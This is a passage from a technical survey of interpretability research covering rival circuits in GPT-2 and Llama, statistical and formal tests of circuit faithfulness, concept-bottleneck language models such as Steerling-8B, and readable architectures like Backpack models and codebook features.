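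These counts overstate the number of different mechanisms, because adding a harmless connection to a circuit produces another circuit that is counted separately, and a task with only four possible inputs allows many ways to label the neurons. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once also had fewer explanations. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

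### How much circuits vary in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search and compare the circuits it finds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either, so identical circuits score 1.

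Resampling the original prompts at random gave an average overlap of only 0.56, compared with 0.79 for new prompts of the same kind and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, although the paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement. Part of the variation comes from the model itself, since the exact effect of an edge in GPT-2 small typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. Gradient estimates added noise, often pushing the standard deviation above the mean.

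The settings of the search mattered even more. On the task of completing the end year of a war, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each differed from the full model on about 20% of prompts, yet they shared only three edges. The overlap was even lower, 0.071, between Mary-and-John circuits, but these differed from the model at least 69% of the time, so their low overlap is stronger evidence of failed searches than of rival mechanisms.

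Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Unstable results may come from too few prompts or poor estimates, and better methods could fix both. Non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

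*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) deliberately searches for rival circuits. It uses the mask-learning method DiscoGP and sets everything outside the circuit to zero. Once one search has found a set of edges $R$, the next search adds a penalty for reusing them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e).$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges, $l_e$ is the adjustable score for edge $e$, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is close to 1 when the search is likely to keep that edge.

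On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name 100% of the time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across the two. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit scored above 91%.

The penalty makes circuits differ more than they do in ordinary searches. Without it, the circuits from two searches with different random starting points overlapped by 18.5% on the Mary-and-John task. Even so, the circuits from 20 such searches shared only 20 of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one of them.

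The two circuits are also less separate than their 4.1% edge overlap suggests, because they share 64% of their heads and MLPs. Much of the difference between them lies in how the same components are connected. Removing the first circuit's 1,158 edges leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy still falls to 46%, about chance, so the second circuit does not simply take over. (The search favours circuits whose removal has this effect.) Either the 96 shared edges are vital to the second circuit, or the rest of the model interferes with it. This makes it hard to see the two circuits as independent mechanisms running side by side in the intact model.

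There are also fewer rival circuits when a circuit has to reproduce more of the model's output. The same study ran Edge Pruning, which replaces missing values with those from a corrupted prompt instead of zeros. The lowest overlap between two runs was 6% when the circuit only had to favour the right name, and 34% when it had to match the full model's probabilities for every token. Zero ablation is therefore not the only source of rival circuits.

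### A circuit with three edges

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* finds a circuit with three edges by intersecting the circuits from many searches and testing what was left. The circuit runs from the token input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero), and from that head to the logits. With everything else set to zero, the circuit picks the right name 86.7% of the time.

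This head is surprising to find there because Wang and colleagues had classified it as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the right name in the intact model. The likely explanation is that the three-edge circuit cuts off the head's queries and keys, so the head attends equally to every token. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the logits of the names it attends to would lower "John" more, leaving "Mary" ahead. If this is right, the circuit solves the task by a method the full model does not use.

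Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%. Testing edges one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded all three found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. But when the search treated sentences with the two names in different orders as separate tasks, it again found small circuits that worked well without the three edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that the task has no indispensable core.

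### Why there might be so many

The paper also offers a theoretical explanation based on how many circuits are possible. The number of ways to choose 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges has over 1,900 digits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. If the possible effects are divided into small cells and there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must land in the same cell. With enough circuits per cell, some pair in the same cell will have few edges in common. The two circuits' logits are nearly equal, so they make the same predictions as long as the top answer is far enough ahead.

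This argument makes rival circuits plausible, but it does not prove that GPT-2 has them. It assumes that edge effects add up, even when a circuit leaves out over 95% of the edges. The errors that Zhang and Wang found when patching single components make this doubtful. Each prompt added to the test also multiplies the number of cells, so the guarantee weakens as the test gets harder. Most importantly, two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but the proof needs a separate assumption to show that they agree with the full model. The experiments are therefore better evidence for rival circuits than the theorem is.

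### Sufficient, necessary and actually used

A circuit is sufficient if it can do the task alone, and necessary if the model fails without it. Neither property shows how the intact model does the task. Suppose a model's logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John" is the sum of the outputs of four parts, A, B, C and D. When "Mary" is right, A and B each contribute 2 and C contributes −2. D contributes 2 if C's output is zero, and nothing otherwise. When "John" is right, all the signs reverse. The table shows the score in favour of the right name, which is 2 for the full model.

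| Part | Contribution in the full model | Score with only this part | Score without this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | −2 | −2 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A alone matches the full model's score exactly, because ablating B and C removes two contributions that cancel out. A is also necessary, since the score falls to zero without it. The same is true of B, so neither can be the whole mechanism. D alone also matches the score, although the full model never uses it. Setting C to zero switches D on, much as ablating GPT-2's name movers activates its backup heads.

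Replacing the missing parts with their values on a "John" prompt would make D fail. C would no longer be zero, so D would stay off and the model would answer "John". A would still pass, because B and C also cancel on that prompt. A search that learns a mask does not favor the parts the model uses over others that score well.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that interventions can activate "dormant pathways" and misrepresent how a model works. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that such an explanation can still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. In the example above, A alone predicts the score on every normal prompt, but someone who removed C because it was outside the circuit would triple the score. A developer who removes the circuit for a dangerous behaviour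 also needs to know whether another one can take over.

### Tests for luck and instability

Shi and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests of whether a circuit is faithful and minimal. These reduce the risk of being misled by a lucky sample of prompts, but as Méloux and colleagues point out, they test one fixed circuit and not the stability of the search that found it. More prompts would not help with the example either, because A, B and D all match the full model on every prompt.

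Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that a circuit will not change if someone makes a few changes to the dataset. Their method deletes each example with probability $p$, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if the component almost always appears, meaning in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the searches. With 99.9% confidence, the components it keeps would then stay the same after any

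$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the usual settings in their image experiments, $r$ is 1. Larger datasets allowed values of up to 59. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit had 58% fewer edges than the best one from EAP-IG alone, with the same 100% accuracy.

A stable circuit can still be the wrong one. Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 kinds of object in an image classifier and tested them on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. The full model was right 7% of the time, while the certified circuits averaged 94%, which they take as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own object, so a circuit that labeled every image a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles. The circuits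 also don't explain what the model does with these photographs, because the model gets almost all of them wrong and the circuits get most of them right.

### Tests with more realistic replacements

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis about which parts belong to a circuit and what information each part carries. Researchers replace each part's value with its value from another prompt where that information is the same. If a head carries only the position of the repeated name, for example, its value from any prompt with the name in the same position should work equally well. Parts that supposedly don't matter get values from random prompts. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still do the task.

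All the values come from real prompts, so this would rule out D in the example. A passes if B and C take their values from the same random prompt, because they then cancel. If they take them from different prompts, the model gives the wrong name a quarter of the time (assuming "Mary" and "John" are right equally often). Passing the test doesn't prove a hypothesis, because errors in the hypothesis can cancel out.

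Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace sampling with proof. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network and use verification software to check that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. One version of the check covers every input in a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. Another covers every set of values that the parts outside the circuit could have when the network runs on an input from such a region. The values in each set must all come from the same input, so this version would reject D but still accept both A and B.

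They also show why the definition of a minimal circuit matters, using a toy network that combines six parts through XOR. One three-part circuit fails if it loses any single part but still works without a particular two, because those two cancel. A search that removes parts one at a time would stop too early. A stricter definition requires that no set of parts can be removed, but more than one circuit can meet it. One two-part circuit fails if it loses either part or both, yet a completely separate part does the same job alone.

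Hadad and colleagues tested their methods only on image models. According to Anani and colleagues, the verification software limits the approach to small models and datasets.

### Removing parts in every combination

In the example, a stricter test requires the score to stay at 2 whichever parts outside the circuit one removes. A alone fails, because removing B but not C lowers the score to 0. The smallest circuit that passes is A, B and C, which are exactly the parts that the full model uses.

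Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this demand into a method called parameter decomposition. Instead of choosing among heads or neurons, it splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes to another, $U_c$. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition. Training optimizes the pieces so that each input needs as few of them as possible, and so that fully or partly removing any combination of the pieces it doesn't need leaves the output almost unchanged.

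There are too many combinations of pieces to try them all. An earlier method sampled combinations at random, which can miss harmful ones. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unneeded pieces each raise a logit by 0.01 and another 1,000 each lower it by 0.01. Removing a random half of the 2,000 typically changes the logit by about 0.2, but removing only the pieces that raise it lowers it by 10. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage, and training adjusts the pieces to reduce that damage.

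They applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. Many pieces in attention layers spanned several heads, which suggests that heads are not always the right units for a circuit. To check their understanding further, they edited some pieces by hand and changed how the model predicts emotions in a way they had planned.

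The guarantee depends on the optimiser, which may miss a more damaging combination. It is also unclear how strong the adversary should be. Like zero ablation, the adversary can put the model into states that no real input produces, so a decomposition that fails may still correctly describe what the model does on ordinary text.

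## Models that predict through named concepts

A search of a trained model can turn up many circuits for one behaviour, partly because training did not specify the units of explanation. Another approach is to choose and name the units in advance, then train the model to predict through them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that this reduces the problem of rival explanations. Two training runs would still produce different weights, but both models would have to divide their predictions among the same named concepts.

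Steerling-8B is an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, which released the weights in February 2026 and the full paper in August. It builds on an idea that researchers first developed for classifiers.

### The original concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It works in two stages:

$$x \xrightarrow{\;g\;} \hat{c} \xrightarrow{\;f\;} \hat{y}.$$

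An encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into scores $\hat{c}$ for a list of named concepts, and a predictor $f$ uses only those scores to produce the output. A bird classifier might score "red wings" and "hooked beak" and choose a species from the scores. If $f$ is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of the concept scores. Someone who notices a wrong score for "hooked beak" can correct it and see how the prediction changes. Training requires concept labels for the examples as well as the right answers.

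The predictor cannot use any information that the list of concepts leaves out, which Gao and colleagues describe as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. If two species differ only in leg length and the list has no concept for legs, the classifier cannot tell them apart.

A model can get round this limit through leakage, in which information that a concept's name does not reveal passes through the concept variable or around it. Suppose the score for "red wings" is 0.80 for one species and 0.81 for another. A person would see no meaningful difference, but the predictor can learn to use it to tell the species apart. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), continuous scores improve accuracy but leave a lot of room for hidden information. Yes-or-no scores, with the two stages trained separately, resist leakage much better but make the model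 significantly less accurate.

To avoid leakage, Cagliyan and colleagues replace the concept scores with written captions. A frozen model describes the image, and a separate classifier uses only the text. They call this leakage-free by construction, but they still had to censor class names in the captions, because the classifier could otherwise have taken the answer directly from the text.

### A channel for what has no name

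Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) and Havasi and colleagues (2022) instead gave the predictor a second input, a vector $z$ that carries information missing from the concept list, so that $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}, z)$. This recovers accuracy, but the prediction can then stop depending on the concepts. If $z$ also encodes red wings, correcting the score for "red wings" may not change the prediction.

These hybrid models therefore need a way to keep the concepts out of $z$, the unnamed channel. In 2024, Aya Ismail and co-authors extended the design to generative models, with a loss that pushes the named and unnamed vectors towards right angles to each other. Sun and colleagues brought the hybrid design to large language models in 2025 with CB-LLM. According to Gao and colleagues, CB-LLM uses adversarial training, in which two objectives compete, to remove concept-related information from the unnamed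 channel.

Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to define concepts for particular datasets. The concepts for a collection of news articles included world, sport, business and technology news. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists far too narrow for a general language model, whose training text also covers code, mathematics and scientific writing.

### Labelling the training text

Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas to produce a longer list. It works in three stages:

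1. **Tagging.** Atlas split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, and the language model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B tagged each one for such things as topic, purpose and tone. One chunk of a page about Pokémon got the tags "video-games", "informational-guide" and "neutral", among others. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. **Merging.** An algorithm grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. Atlas dropped about 17,000 clusters whose tags did not belong together, had Mistral name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.
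3. **Annotating.** A smaller model learned to assign the resulting labels from 2.3 million chunks, then labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training text, about 1.5 trillion tokens.

The final list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, but about 80 describe tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups, and 8 relate to alignment.

Mistral also rated how strongly each tag or label was present in its chunk, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 2 means tangential and 3 means moderately present. The original tags averaged 3.62 and the merged concepts 3.50. The smaller model's labels, which Steerling-8B learns from, averaged 2.94, so many of them describe something minor in the text.

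One objection is that Mistral could give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster and then approve it, since a machine supplied both the names and most of the checks on them. Madsen and colleagues responded with a study in which nine people saw only lists of the words that occur unusually often in text with a given label. They proposed names for 100 of these lists and rated whether each formed a recognisable concept. They said it did in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27%, and said it did not in 17%.

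Eight people then rated competing names for 34 of the lists, without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names taken from similar concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

This is good evidence that the names usually fit the words associated with them. It doesn't measure how often Atlas mislabels a passage, because the participants never saw the passages. People did rate samples of 50 chunks from the first two stages, giving scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, but only Mistral rated the labels from the third stage. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not validate each concept individually.

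### The backbone and the concept module

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, and most of it is a 32-layer transformer. It is trained to restore tokens that have been replaced by a mask token. It generates text one block at a time, starting each block as 64 masks and repeatedly filling in the position where it is most confident, rather than working strictly from left to right. Each token can attend to its own block and to all earlier ones.

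Madsen and colleagues chose this backbone partly because concepts often span several tokens and partly because the mask gives the model a trained representation of "no information here". The concept module also works with ordinary next-token models.

The module sits between the last layer and the matrix that produces the logits. It takes the final hidden state $h$ at one position and computes activations between 0 and 1 for 33,732 known concepts, $k_i$, and 101,196 unknown concepts, $u_j$. The known concepts are those from Atlas. The unknown ones have no labels during training, and their role is to represent what the known ones miss. Each concept has a learned vector, $K_i$ or $U_j$, and the module writes the hidden state as

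$$\bar{h} = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\hat{k}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\hat{u}} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}.$$

The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains, and is unrelated to the residual stream. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position.

The logit of a token $y$ is the dot product of $\bar{h}$ with that token's output vector $W_y$. A dot product distributes over a sum, so

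$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i^\top W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j^\top W_y) + \varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

Each concept therefore makes its own contribution to the logit, and nothing in the split is approximate. Suppose the candidate token is "attorney", and the concept "tenant-landlord legal relations" has an activation of 0.9 and a dot product of 2.0 with the token's vector. It contributes 1.8. If another named concept contributes −0.2, the unknown concepts 0.7 and the residual 0.1, the logit is

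$$1.8 - 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 2.4.$$

Deleting the legal concept lowers the logit from 2.4 to 0.6. The residual $\varepsilon$ has to stay fixed, because if the software recomputed it after the deletion, it would make up the missing 1.8 and the logit would return to 2.4.

The probability of "attorney" also depends on how the deletion changes other tokens' logits. If the concept also contributed 1.8 to the logit of "court", deleting it would leave the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities unchanged. The deletion would raise any logits that the concept had been lowering.

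The split would be exact even if the activations were random numbers, because the residual would make up the difference. Exactness therefore does not show that the concepts are useful. Error nodes in circuit tracing similarly make the local replacement model match the original. How much Steerling-8B's split explains depends on how training shapes the activations.

### Training the concepts to carry the prediction

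The Atlas labels apply to whole chunks and not to single tokens. Training therefore combines the activations at different tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$k_c^{\mathrm{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

With activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 at three tokens, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. One loss compares this number with the chunk's label. A second trains the unknown concepts to reconstruct the part of $h$ that the correct known concepts would leave over, and a third penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts. Training also randomly switches off the residual so that the model cannot rely on it.

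Training on the ordinary language-modelling loss can pull concepts away from their names, because any activation that improves the next prediction lowers the loss, whether or not it fits the concept's name. For much of pretraining, the module therefore replaces some of the model's own activations with the Atlas labels. In a test on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, phasing out this replacement entirely did not affect capability, but the concepts matched their names much less well. Mistral rated the match between each concept's name and the tokens the concept promotes at about 2.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.7 when half the replacement remained.

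In Steerling-8B, the replacement stayed at half or more throughout pretraining, then dropped to zero over a further 150 billion tokens of training, a stage called mid-training. This time the rating did not fall, and it reached 3.81 after instruction fine-tuning.

It is harder to judge how well the model detects concepts. Madsen and colleagues report a concept loss of 0.002, but this is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. If a typical chunk has eight labels, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would also score about 0.002. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2%. This is the probability that the model scores a passage with the concept higher than one without it.

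### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given type of explanation and intervention, if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

1. **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. **Agreement:** the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention in advance. The predicted and actual changes in the logit differ by no more than a tolerance $\xi$.
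3. **Validity:** training has exposed the model to this kind of intervention.
4. **Interpretation:** the names accurately describe what the variables encode.
5. **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

Nativeness is close to Gao and colleagues' test for intrinsic methods, and the other conditions are additional requirements. In the worked example, deletion lowers the logit by exactly the 1.8 that the split predicts, so $\xi$ is zero. Deletion should also be a familiar change, since most known concepts contribute nothing at a given position. Interpretation and coverage are less certain because they depend on what the model has learned. The definition sets no minimum for $\zeta$, so a model with low coverage can qualify if the person applying the definition accepts it.

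### How much of a prediction the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by comparing the sizes of the three parts of a logit. If the known concepts contribute $a$ in total, the unknown concepts $b$ and the residual $r$, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|a| + |b|}{|a| + |b| + |r|}.$$

In the worked example, the known concepts contribute 1.6 in total, the unknown ones 0.7 and the residual 0.1, so coverage is 2.3/2.4, or 96%. Steerling-8B's average coverage was 85.1% after pretraining, 87.6% after mid-training and 89.3% after instruction fine-tuning, with the residual accounting for the remaining 10.7%.

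Madsen and colleagues report 89.3% for known and unknown concepts combined and give no separate figures, so it is unclear how much of a prediction comes from named concepts. A model that relied almost entirely on unknown concepts could score just as well. The measure can also overstate the concepts' contribution because it ignores signs. If known concepts contribute 10, unknown concepts −9 and the residual 1.4, the logit is again 2.4 and coverage is 93%, but the concepts' net contribution is only 1.

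Guide Labs labels the unknown concepts after training, using the tokens each one promotes most, according to *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026). Some represent British spellings, "you" in six languages, or broken text encoding. They are less coherent than the known concepts, mostly scoring 0.20 to 0.30 on a measure computed from the model's representations, compared with 0.35 to 0.45. This labelling is much like naming the features of a sparse autoencoder, except that the unknown concepts lie on the path that computes the model's output.

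The evidence is mixed on how much the model needs the residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a design without a residual, whose learning curves almost overlapped with those of ordinary models. But when Madsen and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter test model without one, accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Their later design may need the residual more because it stores the unknown concepts' vectors in a compressed form. In a separate test, this compression lowered coverage from about 0.90 to 0.80.

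Guide Labs also deleted the residual from the finished Steerling-8B and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the test on the smaller model, because Steerling-8B had the residual for most of its training, and switching it off at random also trained the model to work without it.

### What the constraint costs

Madsen and colleagues trained next-token and diffusion models with and without the concept module, at backbone sizes from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. The compute budgets they list for the fits run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 50, although they describe the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of compute.

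Madsen and colleagues fitted the lowest achievable loss as a power of compute for each type of model. Adding the concept module changed the exponent from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models, which means that loss falls faster as compute grows. They attribute this faster improvement to a handicap that the concept models have at small sizes. The module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. Its share keeps shrinking with scale only if the concept list stays the same length, and they hope to extend theirs to millions of concepts.

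The constraint's harm to performance, then, does not appear to grow over the range tested. Extrapolating the results to Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much compute as the largest experiment, gave a predicted loss of 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, so the model typically gave the right token about 10% less probability than predicted.

The concept measures also improved with compute in the small models, and most forecasts for Steerling-8B were close. For example, coverage was 87.6%, against a forecast of 91.5%. The forecast for the correlation penalty, which measures how well the model separates known from unknown concepts, depended heavily on the formula. One formula predicted 2.16 and another predicted 0.62, and the actual value was 1.55.

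Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with open models from other groups, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. They do not compare it with an 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way without the module, which would be the most direct test of how much the module reduces performance at full size. The table shows average benchmark scores, in percent, for the base models (seven benchmarks) and for the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions (six benchmarks).

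| Model | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model's score is about 11% below the peers' average of 57.8, which fits the paper's "approximately 10%". After fine-tuning, the gap grows to 26%. The peers are also old by current standards, dating from 2023 to early 2025.

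These gaps cannot be attributed to the concept module alone, because Steerling-8B was also trained with less compute and on text that contained little mathematics or code. Madsen and colleagues also found that they had masked too many tokens late in pretraining, which lowered the model's scores on knowledge and reasoning tests until mid-training restored them.

### Steering with concepts

If a concept's vector controls part of the output, adding it should push the text towards that concept. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Mistral scored the results from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept appeared and from 0 to 2 for writing quality. Adding the vectors raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

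Madsen and colleagues ran a similar test on 72 concepts and compared steering with describing the concept in the prompt. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

| Stage and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
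| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it clearly reduced quality. Even after mid-training, steering scored only about as well overall as prompting the earlier model.

Steering the pretrained model also failed for many less common concepts, and about a third never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues explain this as a failure of validity, since the model had not encountered injected concepts during pretraining. They therefore added four short phases to mid-training that rewarded the model for activating an injected concept and producing words typical of it. Steering with the concepts then worked better. But because the model practised responding to injections, its steering scores are weak evidence that a concept plays the same role when nobody injects it.

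The exact split also cannot fully predict the effects of this form of steering, because it adds the concept's vector at many layers of the backbone, and the later layers transform the result before it reaches the concept module. When Madsen and colleagues tried to suppress an academic publishing concept by subtracting its contribution directly, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their logits. Their final method lowers the logits of only the tokens that the concept promotes, and also pushes the hidden state away from the concept.

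### Leakage in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B's activations are continuous, so they can carry hidden information, as the bird classifier's scores can. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also encodes gender. The variable's contribution in the split would still be correct, and deleting the variable would have exactly the predicted effect, but its name would mislead the reader. Madsen and colleagues therefore treat leakage as a failure of interpretation, not of agreement.

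They discourage leakage during training through the concept labels and the penalty on correlation between known and unknown concepts. The penalty detects only linear overlap, which they argue is the right kind to remove because contributions to a logit add up linearly. After instruction fine-tuning, however, the measured overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86, the highest of the three values they report.

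None of the paper's measures directly tests whether a known concept encodes information beyond what its name describes. The check on promoted tokens would miss the sports example, because a "sports" variable that was more active in passages about men could still promote the same sporting words. A better test would take passages that are equally about sport and try to predict gender from the activation of "sports" alone.

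### What stays opaque

The concept module explains only the last step of the computation. In the worked example, it shows that "tenant-landlord legal relations" added 1.8 to the logit of "attorney", but not how 32 layers of attention and MLPs identified the concept as relevant. The list of concepts could be identical whether the model reached a legal conclusion through sound or faulty reasoning.

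Guide Labs offers two other kinds of explanation, but neither fills this gap. The first estimates how much each prompt token affected an output by averaging gradients between the mask and the real token. This relates inputs to outputs but does not describe the steps between them. The second retrieves training passages with similar representations, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused the output.

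They define inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions rather than total mechanistic transparency, and they acknowledge that it does not cover every neuron or attention head. Explaining why a concept became active would still require circuit analysis of the backbone.

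## Architectures whose operations can be read directly

Guide Labs compiled a list of concepts before it trained Steerling-8B. Other designs need no such list. They change how a layer computes so that training produces units people can inspect, and researchers then work out what the units mean. Most of these designs began before 2025, including the SoLU activation function and B-cos networks (2022) and Backpack models, codebook features and Transformer Programs (2023).

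### Backpack models: predictions as sums of word senses

In an ordinary transformer, the vector for a word changes at every layer as the model mixes in information from the rest of the sentence. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, instead give each word in the vocabulary $k$ sense vectors that stay the same in every sentence. The model's output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the senses of all the words so far:

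$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i}\,\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell, \qquad \text{logits} = E^{\top} o_i.$$

Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the word at position $j$, $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ is a nonnegative weight, and $E$ holds one output vector for each word in the vocabulary.

Most of the models have 16 senses per word, which are not dictionary meanings. For "science", sense 3 promotes "fiction" and "denial", sense 7 promotes "replication", sense 8 promotes "experiments" and "rats", and sense 10 promotes "settled". Suppose the text so far is "They say the science is". If sense 10 of "science" has a weight of 0.6 and a dot product of 5 with the output vector for "settled", it adds 3 to the logit of "settled". If sense 3 has a weight of 0.1 and a dot product of 6 with the output vector for "fiction", it adds 0.6 to the logit of "fiction". The dot products are the same in every sentence,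 and only the weights change. Researchers can therefore list in advance which words a sense promotes, and an edit to a sense pushes predictions the same way wherever the model uses it.

Hewitt and colleagues used this to reduce gender bias. After prompts such as "My CEO said that", the Backpack gave the likelier of "he" and "she" 4.34 times the probability of the other on average. For many professions, sense 10 encoded the stereotype. Deleting it lowered the ratio to 2.88, and choosing how much to remove for each profession lowered it to 2.16. An ordinary transformer's ratio started at 7.02 and hardly changed when they removed a gender direction from the profession's embedding. The bias that remained in the Backpack must come from other senses or other words.

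The largest Backpack had 170 million parameters. Of these, 124 million belonged to an ordinary transformer that computes the weights, and 46 million to the senses. It predicted web text about as well as a 124-million-parameter transformer, so the readable sum required about 37% more parameters. It also took longer to train and scored 76.3% on a test of English grammar, compared with 81.9% for the transformer.

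The transformer that computes the weights is still opaque. We can see from the sum that sense 10 of "science" received a weight of 0.6, but not why. Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and that they believe no architecture is. They also warn that a list of a sense's top words shows only a small part of what the sense does, because every sense raises or lowers the logit of every word.

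Later work has mostly extended Backpacks to new languages. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) learns senses for Chinese characters, and *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) uses pairs of translated sentences to align senses across languages. Gao and colleagues question the design because a sum of fixed vectors may not capture senses that interact in nonlinear ways. Hewitt and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection, arguing that a network that recognises a negation, for example, can adjust the weights on the senses accordingly. This may well work, but it moves more of the computation into that network, which nobody can read.

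### Codebook features: a few discrete codes

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, make a model's hidden states discrete. After an attention head or an MLP computes its output $a$, the model compares $a$ with thousands of learned vectors, called codes, and replaces it with the sum of the $k$ codes that point in the most similar directions:

$$a \;\to\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i, \qquad S = \text{the } k \text{ codes with the highest cosine similarity to } a.$$

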